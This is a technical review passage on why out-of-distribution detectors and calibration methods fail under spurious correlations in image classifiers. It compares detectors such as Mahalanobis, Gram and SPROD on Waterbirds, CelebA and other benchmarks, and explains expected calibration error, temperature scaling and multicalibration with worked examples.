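The covariance matrix Σ describes how much the training representations vary around their class means, so a deviation counts for more in a direction where the representations vary little.

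**The Gram score** depends on which visual patterns occur together. One layer of the network produces a matrix F with a row for each pattern and a column for each position in the image. The Gram matrix is

G = F Fᵀ

and its entry G_ij is large when patterns i and j are both strong at the same positions. The detector stores the lowest and highest value of each entry among the training images of each class. For a new image, it measures how far each entry falls outside the range for the predicted class and adds up these deviations δ:

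S(x) = −Σ δ(G_ij)

An entry inside its range has δ = 0. Outside the range, δ is the distance to the nearest limit divided by the size of that limit. The full method sums over several layers and also uses higher powers of F.

MSP, ODIN and energy are output-based scores, and Mahalanobis and Gram are feature-based. The next table shows their results when the correlation was 90% on ColorMNIST, 70% on Waterbirds and about 80% on CelebA. All values are percentages, and the non-spurious columns show averages over three test sets.

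| Score | FPR95, spurious | FPR95, non-spurious | AUROC, spurious | AUROC, non-spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ColorMNIST** | | | | |
| MSP | 42.99 | 3.15 | 77.75 | 99.13 |
| ODIN | 38.06 | 1.88 | 78.78 | 99.01 |
| Energy | 30.45 | 7.65 | 86.74 | 97.54 |
| Mahalanobis | 14.97 | 0.04 | 88.65 | 99.54 |
| Gram | 4.33 | 0.05 | 96.89 | 99.40 |
| **Waterbirds** | | | | |
| MSP | 74.68 | 47.53 | 79.22 | 92.34 |
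| ODIN | 77.25 | 34.06 | 81.04 | 93.48 |
| Energy | 74.22 | 37.35 | 80.98 | 92.50 |
| Mahalanobis | 69.35 | 0.80 | 82.73 | 99.51 |
| Gram | 58.25 | 0.65 | 87.33 | 99.71 |
| **CelebA** | | | | |
| MSP | 83.70 | 22.60 | 68.22 | 90.21 |
| ODIN | 81.07 | 11.49 | 75.22 | 89.11 |
| Energy | 71.28 | 13.94 | 82.04 | 97.51 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.75 | 2.33 | 83.12 | 98.93 |
| Gram | 81.21 | 3.11 | 68.58 | 98.96 |

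On all three datasets, all five scores have a higher FPR95 and a lower AUROC on spurious inputs than on non-spurious ones. The two feature-based scores almost solve the non-spurious problem. On Waterbirds, switching from MSP to Mahalanobis cuts the share of accepted non-spurious images from 47.5% to 0.8%, but the share of accepted landscapes only falls from 74.7% to 69.4%. The Mahalanobis detector would look nearly perfect if it were tested only on house numbers.

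No score is best on every dataset. The Gram score is by far the best on the coloured digits and also leads on the landscapes, but its AUROC on bald men is about as low as MSP's. Energy has the best FPR95 on bald men. The table has no standard deviations, so a five-point gap between two scores is only weak evidence that one is better. The version Ming and colleagues published at AAAI omits the Gram score.

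The feature-based results may also be somewhat optimistic. According to Zhang and Ranganath, Ming and colleagues combined features from all layers of the network, which requires some OOD images for validation. An engineer who does not know what kinds of unfamiliar images the network will encounter may not have suitable ones.

The 2025 paper *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* makes a more general criticism that helps explain these results. It argues that such detectors test whether the prediction is unconfident or the internal representation is unusual, rather than whether the input comes from a different distribution. An image of an empty lake need not produce an unconfident prediction or an unusual representation.

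### A classifier can use the background and still look invariant

Ming and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for these failures. A common proposal for removing spurious features is to collect training images from several environments, such as different regions or habitats, and look for an invariant classifier, meaning one whose best weights are the same in all of them. Researchers hope this classifier will ignore the background, because the relation between background and label changes from one environment to the next. Ming and colleagues prove in Lemma 2 that an invariant classifier can still use the background.

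The setting is the Gaussian model of the previous section, now with several environments. The core features have mean y·μ_core and variance σ²_core in all of them. The spurious features form a list z_s of d numbers, with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e² in environment e. Suppose there are no more environments than spurious features and the mean vectors μ_e are linearly independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Then there is a direction p of length 1 and a number β > 0 such that

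p·μ_e / σ_e² = β in every environment.

Suppose the classifier receives the core features and a single number, p·z_s, that summarises the background. Its best weights are 2μ_core/σ²_core on the core features and 2β on p·z_s in every environment.

The proof uses only linear algebra. The condition p·μ_e = σ_e² gives one linear equation for each environment, with the d components of p as unknowns. These equations always have a solution because the mean vectors are linearly independent. Rescaling the solution to length 1 changes the ratio p·μ_e/σ_e² by the same factor in every environment, and the new ratio is β. The weight 2β then follows from the formula 2μ/σ² for a single Gaussian feature.

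Suppose two background features each have variance 1 in two environments. Their means for waterbirds are (1, 0.5) in the first environment and (3, −1) in the second. The second feature points towards "waterbird" in one environment and "landbird" in the other, but the combination 0.6 times the first feature plus 0.8 times the second has mean 1 for waterbirds in both. A classifier that uses this combination gives it a weight of 2 in both environments and so passes the test for invariance.

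### Why some empty scene always gets high confidence

Theorem 1 applies this classifier to an input that has background features but no class signal. In the model, "no class signal" means that the input's core part z_out is perpendicular to μ_core, the direction that separates the classes. Let η be the share of waterbirds among the birds. The log-odds of "waterbird" are then

L = (2/σ²_core)·(μ_core·z_out) + 2β·(p·z_s) + log[η/(1 − η)]

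The first term is zero because the two vectors are perpendicular. Only the background and the class frequencies remain, and the background term can take any value. For any probability c between 0 and 1, the classifier therefore assigns exactly c to "waterbird" when

p·z_s = (1/2β) · log[c(1 − η) / (η(1 − c))]

With β = 1 and equally common classes, a probability of 99% requires a background value of 2.3. In the two-environment example, waterbird backgrounds have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so about one in ten reaches that value. An average waterbird background gives a probability of 88%. A classifier that used only the core features would give the same empty scene a probability of 50%.

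The theorem proves that confident spurious OOD inputs exist, but not that they are common. It holds for any β above zero, however small. If β were 0.01, a probability of 99% would require a background value of 230. Nearly all backgrounds would lie within a few units of zero, so such an input would never occur in practice. How often confident errors occur depends on how strongly a trained network uses the background, which only experiments can measure. Similarly, Lemma 2 proves that an invariant classifier using the background exists, but not that training will find it.

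The theorem is also about the classifier's posterior, the class probabilities it gives for an input, so a detector that uses other information could still detect the problem. Suppose the core feature averages +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each class. An empty lake with a value of 0 is then ten standard deviations from both classes. A Mahalanobis detector using these features would easily reject it, even if the background made the classifier 99% sure of "waterbird". The theorem does not explain why the Mahalanobis score accepted 69% of the landscapes in the experiment.

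Ming and colleagues tested whether training for invariance helps by comparing standard training with five alternatives. These included invariant risk minimisation, which searches for features that allow the same best classifier in every environment, and a group-robust method. On Waterbirds at r = 0.7, the alternatives had an FPR95 between 70.8% and 73.8%, compared with 74.2% for standard training. On CelebA, they had an FPR95 between 68.8% and 72.4%, compared with 71.3% for standard training. The differences are within the variation between runs on both datasets, and much smaller than it on Waterbirds.

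Ming and colleagues regard this result as support for their theory, but Zhang and Ranganath offer another explanation. The experiment used the backgrounds as environments, so one contained only water and the other only land, and doing well on water did not restrict how the model treated land. They also point out that the experiment's software library requires every environment to contain all classes, so the group-robust method could not treat waterbirds on land as a separate group. It could only give more weight to land images as a whole, which leaves the link between background and label intact. The poor results may therefore come from the choice of environments. In Zhang and Ranganath's own experiments, a reweighted loss that broke this link improved detection.

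### Are the test images really outside the classes?

In the CelebA test, a bald man has no grey hair, so "not grey hair" is arguably the right answer for him, and a detector that accepts his picture has arguably made no mistake. Baldness is also an ordinary part of a "not this colour" class. According to *Decompose and Compose* (2024), more than 8% of the people in CelebA who are not blond are bald or wear hats, compared with about 0.05% of blond people.

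Ming and colleagues do not say whether they removed bald men from the training images labelled "not grey". If they did not, some of the test images meant to be unfamiliar resemble images the network was trained on. Later work has the same problem. Zhang and Ranganath used bald people as OOD inputs for a classifier of blond and non-blond hair. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) kept the grey-hair task and its bald men. Zohrabi and colleagues used bald men again in their benchmark of eleven detectors, although they mention noise in CelebA's labels.

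Whether this matters depends on what the detector is for. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) calls OOD detection "notoriously ill-defined" and separates new-class detection from failure detection, which looks for inputs that the model gets wrong. If bald men count as "not grey-haired", they don't belong to a new class, and the FPR95 for images of them doesn't measure new-class detection.

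The objection doesn't undermine the result as a test of failure detection. The networks labelled 86.5% of the bald men "grey hair", which is wrong on either reading, and the energy detector accepted 71.3% of all the bald men. If both averages come from the same networks, at least 57.8% of the bald men were labelled "grey hair" and accepted, even if the detector accepted all of the 13.5% who got the other label, so a system that relied on this detector would have recorded most of the bald men as grey-haired.

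Gender may explain these errors, but the cause is harder to establish. Ming and colleagues report that the training set had 7,398 images in each class, with 6,136 men among the grey-haired people and 1,262 among the others. Since 83% of the men had grey hair, a model using only gender would be justified in giving "grey hair" that probability for any man. But the networks may instead have reacted to the pale top of the head or to signs of age, since older men are more likely to be both bald and grey. A plot of the internal representations does not clearly show that gender dominates. Men and women are well mixed within each class, and the bald men lie between the two classes and partly overlap with them. However, the plot cannot settle the question, because it reduces many dimensions to two and can distort distances.

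The landscapes do not have this problem, since an empty lake shows neither a waterbird nor a landbird, but they are artificial. Every training image has a bird pasted onto it, and a real photograph of water will often show something else, such as a boat, whose features could make the image easier or harder to detect. The 74% acceptance rate therefore does not estimate how often a detector would fail in use.

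Inputs that share their setting with the training data are common. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, a factory wants to find defective products, which appear on the same factory floor as the working ones, so a familiar background doesn't indicate whether a product is sound. A motion-triggered camera in a wildlife survey would photograph an empty lake whenever the wind moved the reeds. Zohrabi and colleagues' test set includes real photographs with only the spurious feature, such as bird feeders without birds, and classifiers consistently assign these photographs to a known class.

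## Do detectors that compare internal features do better?

Detectors that compare internal features often do better, but their advantage depends heavily on which network supplies the features. In the Waterbirds experiment of Ming and colleagues, the feature-based Mahalanobis score accepted 69% of the landscapes without birds. When Zohrabi and colleagues took features from a larger network that they had not trained on Waterbirds, a detector that compared each image with its nearest training images accepted only 5% of the landscapes. On bald men from CelebA, however, none of the twelve detectors they tested did much better than guessing. In *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, plain softmax confidence beat the Mahalanobis score on both datasets.

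### How SPROD works

Zohrabi and colleagues propose SPROD, a detector that represents each class by several typical points instead of one. A frozen network, meaning one that has already learned from other photographs and whose weights stay fixed, turns each training image into a list of features. SPROD rescales this list to length 1 and then carries out three further stages.

1. Average the features of all images in a class. This average is the class's prototype.
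2. Find the nearest prototype for every training image and split each class by the result. Waterbirds that lie nearest the waterbird prototype form one set, and waterbirds that lie nearest the landbird prototype form another. The average of each set becomes a new prototype.
3. Reassign every image to the nearest of its own class's new prototypes, then compute the averages again.

SPROD scores a new image as the negative of its distance to the nearest prototype of any class. It needs class labels but not group labels or OOD images, and it has no settings to tune.

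The second stage assumes that waterbirds mistaken for landbirds share a spurious feature with landbirds, such as a land background. The model will still classify some waterbirds on land correctly, so they end up in the wrong set and distort its average. The third stage moves most of them out.

A small example, which leaves out the rescaling, shows why the extra prototypes help. Two numbers represent each image, 1 or −1 for the bird's shape and 2 or −2 for the background. A waterbird on water is (1, 2), a waterbird on land is (1, −2), and an empty lake is (0, 2). If 90% of the birds of each kind appear on their usual background, the class averages are (1, 1.6) and (−1, −1.6). SPROD ends up with one prototype for each of the four combinations of bird and background.

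| Image | Distance to nearest class average | Distance to nearest SPROD prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.40 | 0 |
| Waterbird on land | 2.04 | 0 |
| Empty lake | 1.08 | 1 |

With class averages, any threshold that rejects the lake also rejects the waterbird on land. A threshold of 0.5 accepts both birds and rejects the lake if the detector uses four prototypes instead.

Zohrabi and colleagues tested the stages separately on Waterbirds. When the background carried no information, a single prototype per class was already competitive. At a correlation of 90%, all three stages detected fewer landscapes, but the drop was smallest for the full method. They also replaced the split in the second stage with k-means, a standard clustering method that ignores classification errors. This version was only slightly worse on the strongly correlated datasets, which suggests that much of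 the benefit comes from having several prototypes, regardless of how they are found.

### Five datasets and eleven rival detectors

The benchmark includes Waterbirds and CelebA, with blond hair as the CelebA label, and three datasets that test other kinds of spurious feature.

- **UrbanCars** has two spurious features. Its makers pasted urban and country cars onto urban and country backgrounds and added an object from one of the two settings beside each car. The background and the object each match the car 95% of the time. Of 3,996 country cars in the training set, only 10 have both an urban background and an urban object. The spurious OOD inputs have a background and an object but no car.
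- **Animals MetaCoCo** contains 31,625 real photographs of 26 kinds of animal in eight settings, such as grass, snow and water. Zohrabi and colleagues leave out two kinds of animal at a time and use them as the OOD inputs.
- **Spurious ImageNet** supplies photographs that show only a spurious feature, such as a bird feeder, for 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

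Four of the eleven rival detectors are output-based: softmax confidence, the energy score, the largest logit, and KL matching, which compares all the class probabilities with a typical set for each class. Another four are feature-based: the Mahalanobis score; relative Mahalanobis, which corrects for the distance to the training data as a whole; nearest neighbours, which uses the distance to the closest training images; and SHE, which compares an image with stored feature patterns. GradNorm uses the size of a gradient, and ReAct and ViM combine features with logits.

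The table gives AUROC in per cent for features from a frozen ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, at the strongest correlation available in each dataset. The last column is FPR95 averaged over the five datasets.

| Detector | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Animals | Spurious ImageNet | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 62.3 | 46.0 | 38.5 | 79.7 | 83.1 | 88.4 |
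| Energy | 62.0 | 45.4 | 38.4 | 79.9 | 80.6 | 88.9 |
| Largest logit | 62.2 | 45.3 | 38.4 | 80.2 | 81.9 | 88.5 |
| KL matching | 51.2 | 41.7 | 57.0 | 74.2 | 79.6 | 88.3 |
| GradNorm | 79.5 | 38.0 | 46.6 | 74.2 | 85.2 | 83.8 |
| ReAct | 72.9 | 45.6 | 41.3 | 80.1 | 83.6 | 84.0 |
| ViM | 79.6 | 50.4 | 60.7 | 78.6 | 77.4 | 78.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 90.2 | 57.8 | 91.8 | 62.9 | 58.4 | 73.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 59.4 | 33.6 | 47.4 | 81.9 | 68.8 | 91.6 |
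| Nearest neighbours | 98.6 | 54.5 | 91.1 | 79.7 | 77.4 | 58.4 |
| SHE | 88.3 | 42.7 | 73.2 | 54.8 | 83.0 | 70.5 |
| SPROD | 98.8 | 61.6 | 97.4 | 82.1 | 85.3 | 49.1 |

SPROD has the highest AUROC on every dataset. It leads nearest neighbours by only 0.2 points on Waterbirds, but its lead is more than six points on CelebA, UrbanCars and Spurious ImageNet. Zohrabi and colleagues repeated the benchmark with nine other networks, and SPROD had the best average on each.

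Detectors that use features don't always do better. Softmax confidence beats the Mahalanobis score by 17 points with 24 kinds of animal and by 25 points with 100 ImageNet classes. Relative Mahalanobis does about as well as SPROD on the animals but has the worst average of all twelve detectors. Its correction removes the distance that an image has from all the training data alike. In a two-class task, an empty lake probably differs from both kinds of bird in this way, so the correction would remove the difference needed to detect it.

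The CelebA results are poor throughout. SPROD accepts 93.7% of the bald men, while a detector that assigned scores at random would accept 95%. Its AUROC on CelebA stays between 54.8% and 67.1% whichever of the ten networks it uses. The test may again partly explain the poor results, since a bald man arguably belongs to the class without blond hair, and men make up 89% of that class in this training set.

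### Why a score can do worse than guessing

An AUROC of 38.5% means that softmax confidence is usually higher for a scene without a car than for a photograph with one. This can happen when the classifier gives low confidence to minority-group images and high confidence to spurious OOD inputs, as in the toy dataset of Zohrabi and colleagues.

UrbanCars makes this easy to calculate. A cue that matches the car 95% of the time contributes a log-odds of 2.94 towards its usual class. Suppose the car itself contributes 2, as the bird's shape did in the earlier example. A classifier that adds up this evidence correctly would give these results:

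| Image | Log-odds of "urban car" | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Urban car, urban background and object | 2 + 2.94 + 2.94 = 7.89 | 99.96% |
| No car, urban background and object | 2.94 + 2.94 = 5.89 | 99.7% |
| Urban car, one urban and one country cue | 2 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 2 | 88% |
| Urban car, country background and object | 2 − 2.94 − 2.94 = −3.89 | 98%, for "country car" |

The scene without a car gets higher confidence than six of the eight groups. If the test set contained all eight groups in equal numbers, AUROC would be 25%. If it had the same mix as the training set, where 90% of the images belong to the two majority groups, AUROC would be 90%. AUROC therefore depends on the proportion of minority images in the test set as well as on the classifier.

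Reversing such a score is not a safe fix. Softmax confidence on UrbanCars has an AUROC of 52.6% on house numbers and unrelated scenes, so the reversed score would do slightly worse than guessing on those images.

Distances avoid part of the problem because a minority image can still lie close to the few training images of its own group. Softmax discards this information because it uses only the differences between distances. An image at distances 5 and 8 from two classes gets 95% confidence, while an image at distances 1 and 2 gets 73%, although the second image is much closer to the training data. When Zohrabi and colleagues kept SPROD's features and prototypes but passed the distances through softmax before scoring, detection became much worse on the two-class datasets and somewhat worse on the others.

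### Three studies of the Mahalanobis score on Waterbirds

The Mahalanobis score's AUROC on Waterbirds landscapes is 82.7% in Ming and colleagues' study, 90.2% in the table above and 73.8% in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*. Zohrabi and colleagues' appendix and a second version of the score help explain the differences. "Fine-tuned" means that the researchers trained the network further on Waterbirds.

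| Study | Network | Weights | Layers used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Fine-tuned | All | 82.7 |
| *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* | ResNet-18 | Fine-tuned | Several | 84.7 |
| *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* | ResNet-18 | Fine-tuned | Probably the last before the logits | 73.8 |
| Zohrabi and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Frozen | Last before the logits | 74.4 |
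| Zohrabi and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Frozen | Last before the logits | 90.2 |

The choice of layers can explain most of the gap between the two fine-tuned networks. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* also tests an ensemble version of the score that combines several layers. This version's 84.7% is close to the result of Ming and colleagues, who combined all layers. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges and textures, and they may preserve signs that the bird is missing when the last layer has lost them.

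The choice of network matters even more. Zohrabi and colleagues' result falls from 90.2% to 74.4% with a frozen ResNet-18 instead of a ResNet-50. Across their ten frozen networks, it ranges from 74.4% to 99.1%, a wider spread than across the three studies. Size alone does not explain this range. BiT, which has a similar 50-layer design to ResNet-50, reaches 99.1%, while DeiT-B, a large transformer, reaches only 74.9%. How the network was pretrained also seems to matter.

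Correlation strength does not explain the order of the three results, since the 90.2% was obtained at a correlation of 90%, a harder setting than the 70% used for the 82.7% result. Random variation between runs is also too small to explain the order. The standard deviation is 0.1 points for the frozen ResNet-50 and 0.9 for the fine-tuned ResNet-18 with 73.8%. However, these standard deviations may not include the variation Zhang and Ranganath found from changing the seed used to generate the Waterbirds images.

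The studies also disagree about which detector is best. Ming and colleagues found that the Gram score did best on Waterbirds, at 87.3%, but *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* reports 67.0% for it, ten points below softmax confidence. On CelebA, the same paper reports 82.5% for softmax confidence and 59.4% for the Mahalanobis score. In Zohrabi and colleagues' benchmark, softmax confidence is worse than guessing on CelebA. They used a frozen network and a subset of 5,548 training images with a correlation of about 90%, so the difference could come from the network, the data or both. Engineers cannot choose a detector from one of these tables without testing it on the network they will deploy.

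### What fine-tuning does to the features

Zohrabi and colleagues compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, at correlations of 50% and 90%. Fine-tuning generally made detection worse, especially for feature-based detectors. A stronger correlation hurt output-based detectors more.

A likely reason is that fine-tuning rewards only features that separate waterbirds from landbirds. A network pretrained on ImageNet has learned to recognise many kinds of bird and other objects, so its features differ between a lake with a bird and a lake without one. Every Waterbirds training image contains a bird, so the presence of a bird doesn't help predict the label, and fine-tuning can weaken the features that detect it without increasing the loss.

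The table of the three studies does not show this effect clearly, because the frozen and fine-tuned ResNet-18 reach almost the same AUROC, 74.4% and 73.8%. Comparing these two results isolates the effect of fine-tuning only if both experiments used the same correlation and the same images. Zohrabi and colleagues' direct comparison is better evidence, but it covers only one dataset and two related networks.

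The same reasoning might explain why frozen features work so well on Waterbirds and so badly on CelebA. ImageNet pretraining favors features that distinguish birds from lakes much more than features that distinguish a bald head from short dark hair. If this explanation is right, the 98.8% on Waterbirds partly reflects how well the pretraining happened to suit the task.

### The argument that classifiers cannot do this job

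*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that this problem is general. A classifier learns whatever features separate its own classes, and nothing in its training requires it to learn the features that separate those classes from everything else. If the network hasn't learned those features, a better scoring formula can't supply the missing information.

To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, where 50% is chance. The network could separate cats from airplanes and trucks without any feature that separates cats from dogs.

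For larger networks, the paper measures the overlap with an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and OOD images. Real detectors can't be trained this way because they don't have the OOD images in advance. The oracle still made errors on difficult OOD images, and the paper calls the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 100% irreducible. Even for a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, this gap was over five points on images from classes outside ImageNet. But "irreducible" is too strong, because a linear oracle can miss differences that a curved boundary would capture.

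Irrelevant features can also obscure useful ones. When the researchers reduced the features to the number of dimensions that gave the best detection, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But choosing that number required OOD images, and the dimensions that helped with one kind of OOD image made detection worse on others.

Output-based scores have a different problem, because they measure doubt about which class is right rather than whether any class is. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure about them even though they are familiar. Output-based scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%. The opposite error also occurred, with images of striped textures receiving about as much confidence as ordinary ImageNet photographs.

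The paper examines several proposed repairs and finds a limit to each.

- **Combining features and logits** helped on some datasets but had no consistent advantage, and it cannot help where the features already overlap.
- **Measuring uncertainty about the weights**, for example by combining many plausible versions of a network, helps less as the training set grows. More data leave fewer plausible versions, so they agree more, including on OOD inputs.
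- **Training on outliers**, which teaches a network to be unsure about a chosen set of OOD images, improved detection on most test sets. It also reduced accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes under changed conditions, such as noise.
- **Modelling the training images directly** gives the probability p(x) of an image among familiar data, but detection depends on how this compares with its probability among OOD data.

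A one-dimensional example from the paper illustrates the last point. Familiar values are normally distributed with mean 0 and OOD values with mean 2, both with variance 1. A model with the correct mean of 0 ranks values by how close they are to 0, which gives an AUROC of about 85.5%. If the model's mean moves far to the left, it describes the familiar data very poorly, but it now ranks smaller values as more familiar, and AUROC rises to about 92.1%.

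How far the argument applies to spurious correlations depends on the network. It fits a network trained only to separate two kinds of bird, which need not learn to tell whether an image contains a bird at all. It applies less directly to SPROD, whose features come from a network that learned from many other classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* recommends such pretraining as a useful aid, although not a complete solution. The near-perfect Waterbirds results show that distance can be a good substitute for testing directly whether an input is out of distribution, provided the features happen to contain the necessary information. Distance helps little on CelebA, where the features lack that information.

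The most direct alternative is to add a class for "anything else" and train it on examples. The researchers tried this with a classifier of keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as neither keyboards nor porcupines, but failed on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. A wildlife survey could add an "empty scene" class for empty lakes, since its cameras would supply plenty of examples, but that class might not cover a boat or a swimming dog.

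## Can a model be well calibrated on average and wrong about a subgroup?

A model can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong about a subgroup. Calibration compares confidence with accuracy over many images, so slightly underconfident answers on other images can offset confident errors in a rare group. A classifier that uses only the background can have a calibration error of zero and still be 95% confident, and always wrong, about waterbirds on land. Temperature scaling, the usual correction, does not change this. Stricter kinds of calibration can help, but they depend on a good choice of groups or environments.

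### Expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration by the condition

P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1.

A finite test set contains few images with exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort the images into M bins by confidence and compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of images:

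ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here B_m is the set of images in bin m, |B_m| is the number of images in that bin, and n is the total number of images. Suppose a model classifies 100 images. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 95% and gets 51 of those right, or 85%. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 70% and gets 30 right, or 75%. The gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so a model with an ECE of 8 points could be overconfident, underconfident, or overconfident in some bins and underconfident in others.

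Guo and colleagues used 15 bins and found an ECE of 4 to 10 points for most of the networks and datasets they tried. The ECE tended to be higher for networks that were deeper, wider or trained with less weight decay.

### A classifier that uses only the background

Suppose half of the birds are waterbirds and the background agrees with the label 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only the background, and gives it the weight the data justify, is 95% confident about every image.

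| Images | Share of images | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background | 95% | 95% | 100% | −5 points |
| Other background | 5% | 95% | 0% | +95 points |
| All | 100% | 95% | 95% | 0 |

Every image falls into the same bin, and the bin's accuracy equals its confidence, so the ECE is zero. The majority contributes 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 points of underconfidence, which cancels the minority's 0.05 × 95 = 4.75 points of overconfidence. Narrower bins would not separate the two groups, because the model assigns both the same confidence.

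If the background agrees with the label only 50% of the time at test, accuracy falls to 50% and the ECE rises to 45 points. The classifier and the gaps within the two groups have not changed, but the minority now makes up half of the images, so the gaps no longer cancel.

The real Waterbirds data give a similar result, although landbirds outnumber waterbirds. In the training set, 98.4% of the birds on land are landbirds and 85.2% of the birds on water are waterbirds. A classifier that uses these percentages as its confidence on each background has an ECE of zero on the training set and 41.8 points on the test set. It labels every waterbird on land "landbird" with 98.4% confidence, so all of these errors pass the wildlife survey's 90% threshold. It also mislabels every landbird on water, but the biologist sees those birds because their 85.2% confidence is below the threshold.

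### Why temperature scaling does not help

Like ODIN, temperature scaling divides all logits by a temperature T before the softmax, but it leaves the pixels unchanged. A T above 1 lowers every confidence, and no value of T changes the predicted class. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out labelled images. Guo and colleagues found that this method reduced the ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 points for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It reduced the ECE from 9.2 to 1.9 points for a network that identified the 200 species in Caltech-UCSD Birds, the source of the birds in Waterbirds.

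Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. If background and label agree in 95% of the held-out images, as they do in training, the background classifier's 95% confidence already matches its accuracy. The fitted temperature T is therefore 1, and the classifier remains 95% confident that waterbirds on land are landbirds.

Temperature scaling can still remove confidence that the training data do not justify. In the earlier example, a fivefold increase in the log-odds raised the confidence in "landbird" from 72% to 99%. A temperature of 5 would reverse this and bring the confidence back below the survey's threshold, but not below the 72% that the training distribution supports.

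*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) describes a common fix for a known shift, which is to reweight the calibration data to resemble the test data. To apply it here, an engineer would have to know which held-out images belong to the minority and how common such images will be. Even then, one temperature could not distinguish the groups. If the engineer weighted both groups equally, the best T for the background classifier would be infinite and every confidence would be 50%. The ECE would be zero again, but the classifier would still be right about every majority image and wrong about every minority image.

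### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, propose a stricter condition. Let x_i be the probability that a predictor gives to "waterbird" for image i, and let p*_i be the true probability. For a set of images S, let S_v contain the images in S for which x_i = v. The predictor is α-calibrated on S if

|v − average of p*_i over S_v| ≤ α for every v,

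apart from a small share of S that the formal definition exempts. The predictor is α-multicalibrated for a collection C of sets if it is α-calibrated on every set in C. The sets may overlap. Ordinary calibration is the case where C contains only the set of all images.

The algorithm starts from any predictor and repeatedly corrects it:

1. Round the predictor's probabilities to a limited number of values.
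2. Choose a set S from C and a value v, and use labelled images to estimate the share of waterbirds in S_v.
3. If this share differs from v by more than the tolerance, change the prediction for every image in S_v from v to the estimated share.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no set in C shows too large a gap at any value.

Each correction changes which images share a value, so the algorithm has to check the sets again. It must also avoid fitting quirks of the labelled images, because each estimate influences which estimate it needs next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues address this with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect the result. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) stores the corrections in a list and applies them in order to new images.

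The algorithm stops because each correction improves the predictions. If the share of waterbirds in S_v differs from v by d, changing v to that share lowers the mean squared error on those images by d². The error cannot fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited. For the same reason, multicalibration need not make predictions much less accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a predictor can be multicalibrated with a squared error less than 6α above that of the original predictor.

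### Which groups can the algorithm use?

The obvious sets to choose, all images on land and all images on water, would not improve the background classifier because it is already calibrated on both backgrounds. In the example with equally common classes, 5% of the birds on land are waterbirds, and the classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 5% there.

Checking calibration on the set "waterbirds on land" would reveal the error, but nobody can tell whether a new image belongs to that set without knowing its label. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require sets whose members a program can identify from the input. Their example is a forecaster who gives each of ten days an 80% chance of rain, and it rains on eight of them. The forecast was wrong about the two dry days only in hindsight, because nothing distinguished them in advance.

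A pelican in a forest is different because its shape is visible in the picture. Suppose a simple shape test is positive for 80% of waterbirds and 4% of landbirds, whatever the background. Let C contain the images that test positive and those that test negative, and let α be 0.01. For 10,000 images, the algorithm makes these corrections:

| Image | Waterbirds / all images | Probability of "waterbird" before | After |
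|---|---|---|---|
| Water, positive | 3,800 / 3,810 | 95% | 99.7% |
| Water, negative | 950 / 1,190 | 95% | 79.8% |
| Land, positive | 200 / 390 | 5% | 51.3% |
| Land, negative | 50 / 4,610 | 5% | 1.1% |

Nobody had to label the backgrounds, because the old prediction of 5% already identifies the land images and the shape test splits them further. The 200 waterbirds on land that test positive now have a confidence of 51.3%, so the survey sends them to the biologist. Multicalibration corrects only the errors that the sets in C can reveal, and the shape test misses the other 50 waterbirds on land. The classifier now labels those 50 "landbird" with 98.9% confidence, up from 95%.

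These probabilities are also correct only for the mix of images in the training data. If waterbirds and landbirds became equally common on land, 95% of the land images that test positive would show waterbirds, but the predictor would still give those images a probability of 51.3%, so it would be underconfident. If the training data contained no waterbirds on land, the algorithm would have no errors to correct.

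Rare groups make multicalibration expensive. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the number of labelled images needed grows at most in proportion to

log|C| / (α^5.5 · γ^1.5)

where |C| is the number of sets and γ is the share of images in the smallest one. Halving the tolerance raises this bound about 45-fold, and halving the smallest share nearly triples it. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a paper about skin cancer detection, puts the typical requirement of such methods at tens or even hundreds of thousands of samples.

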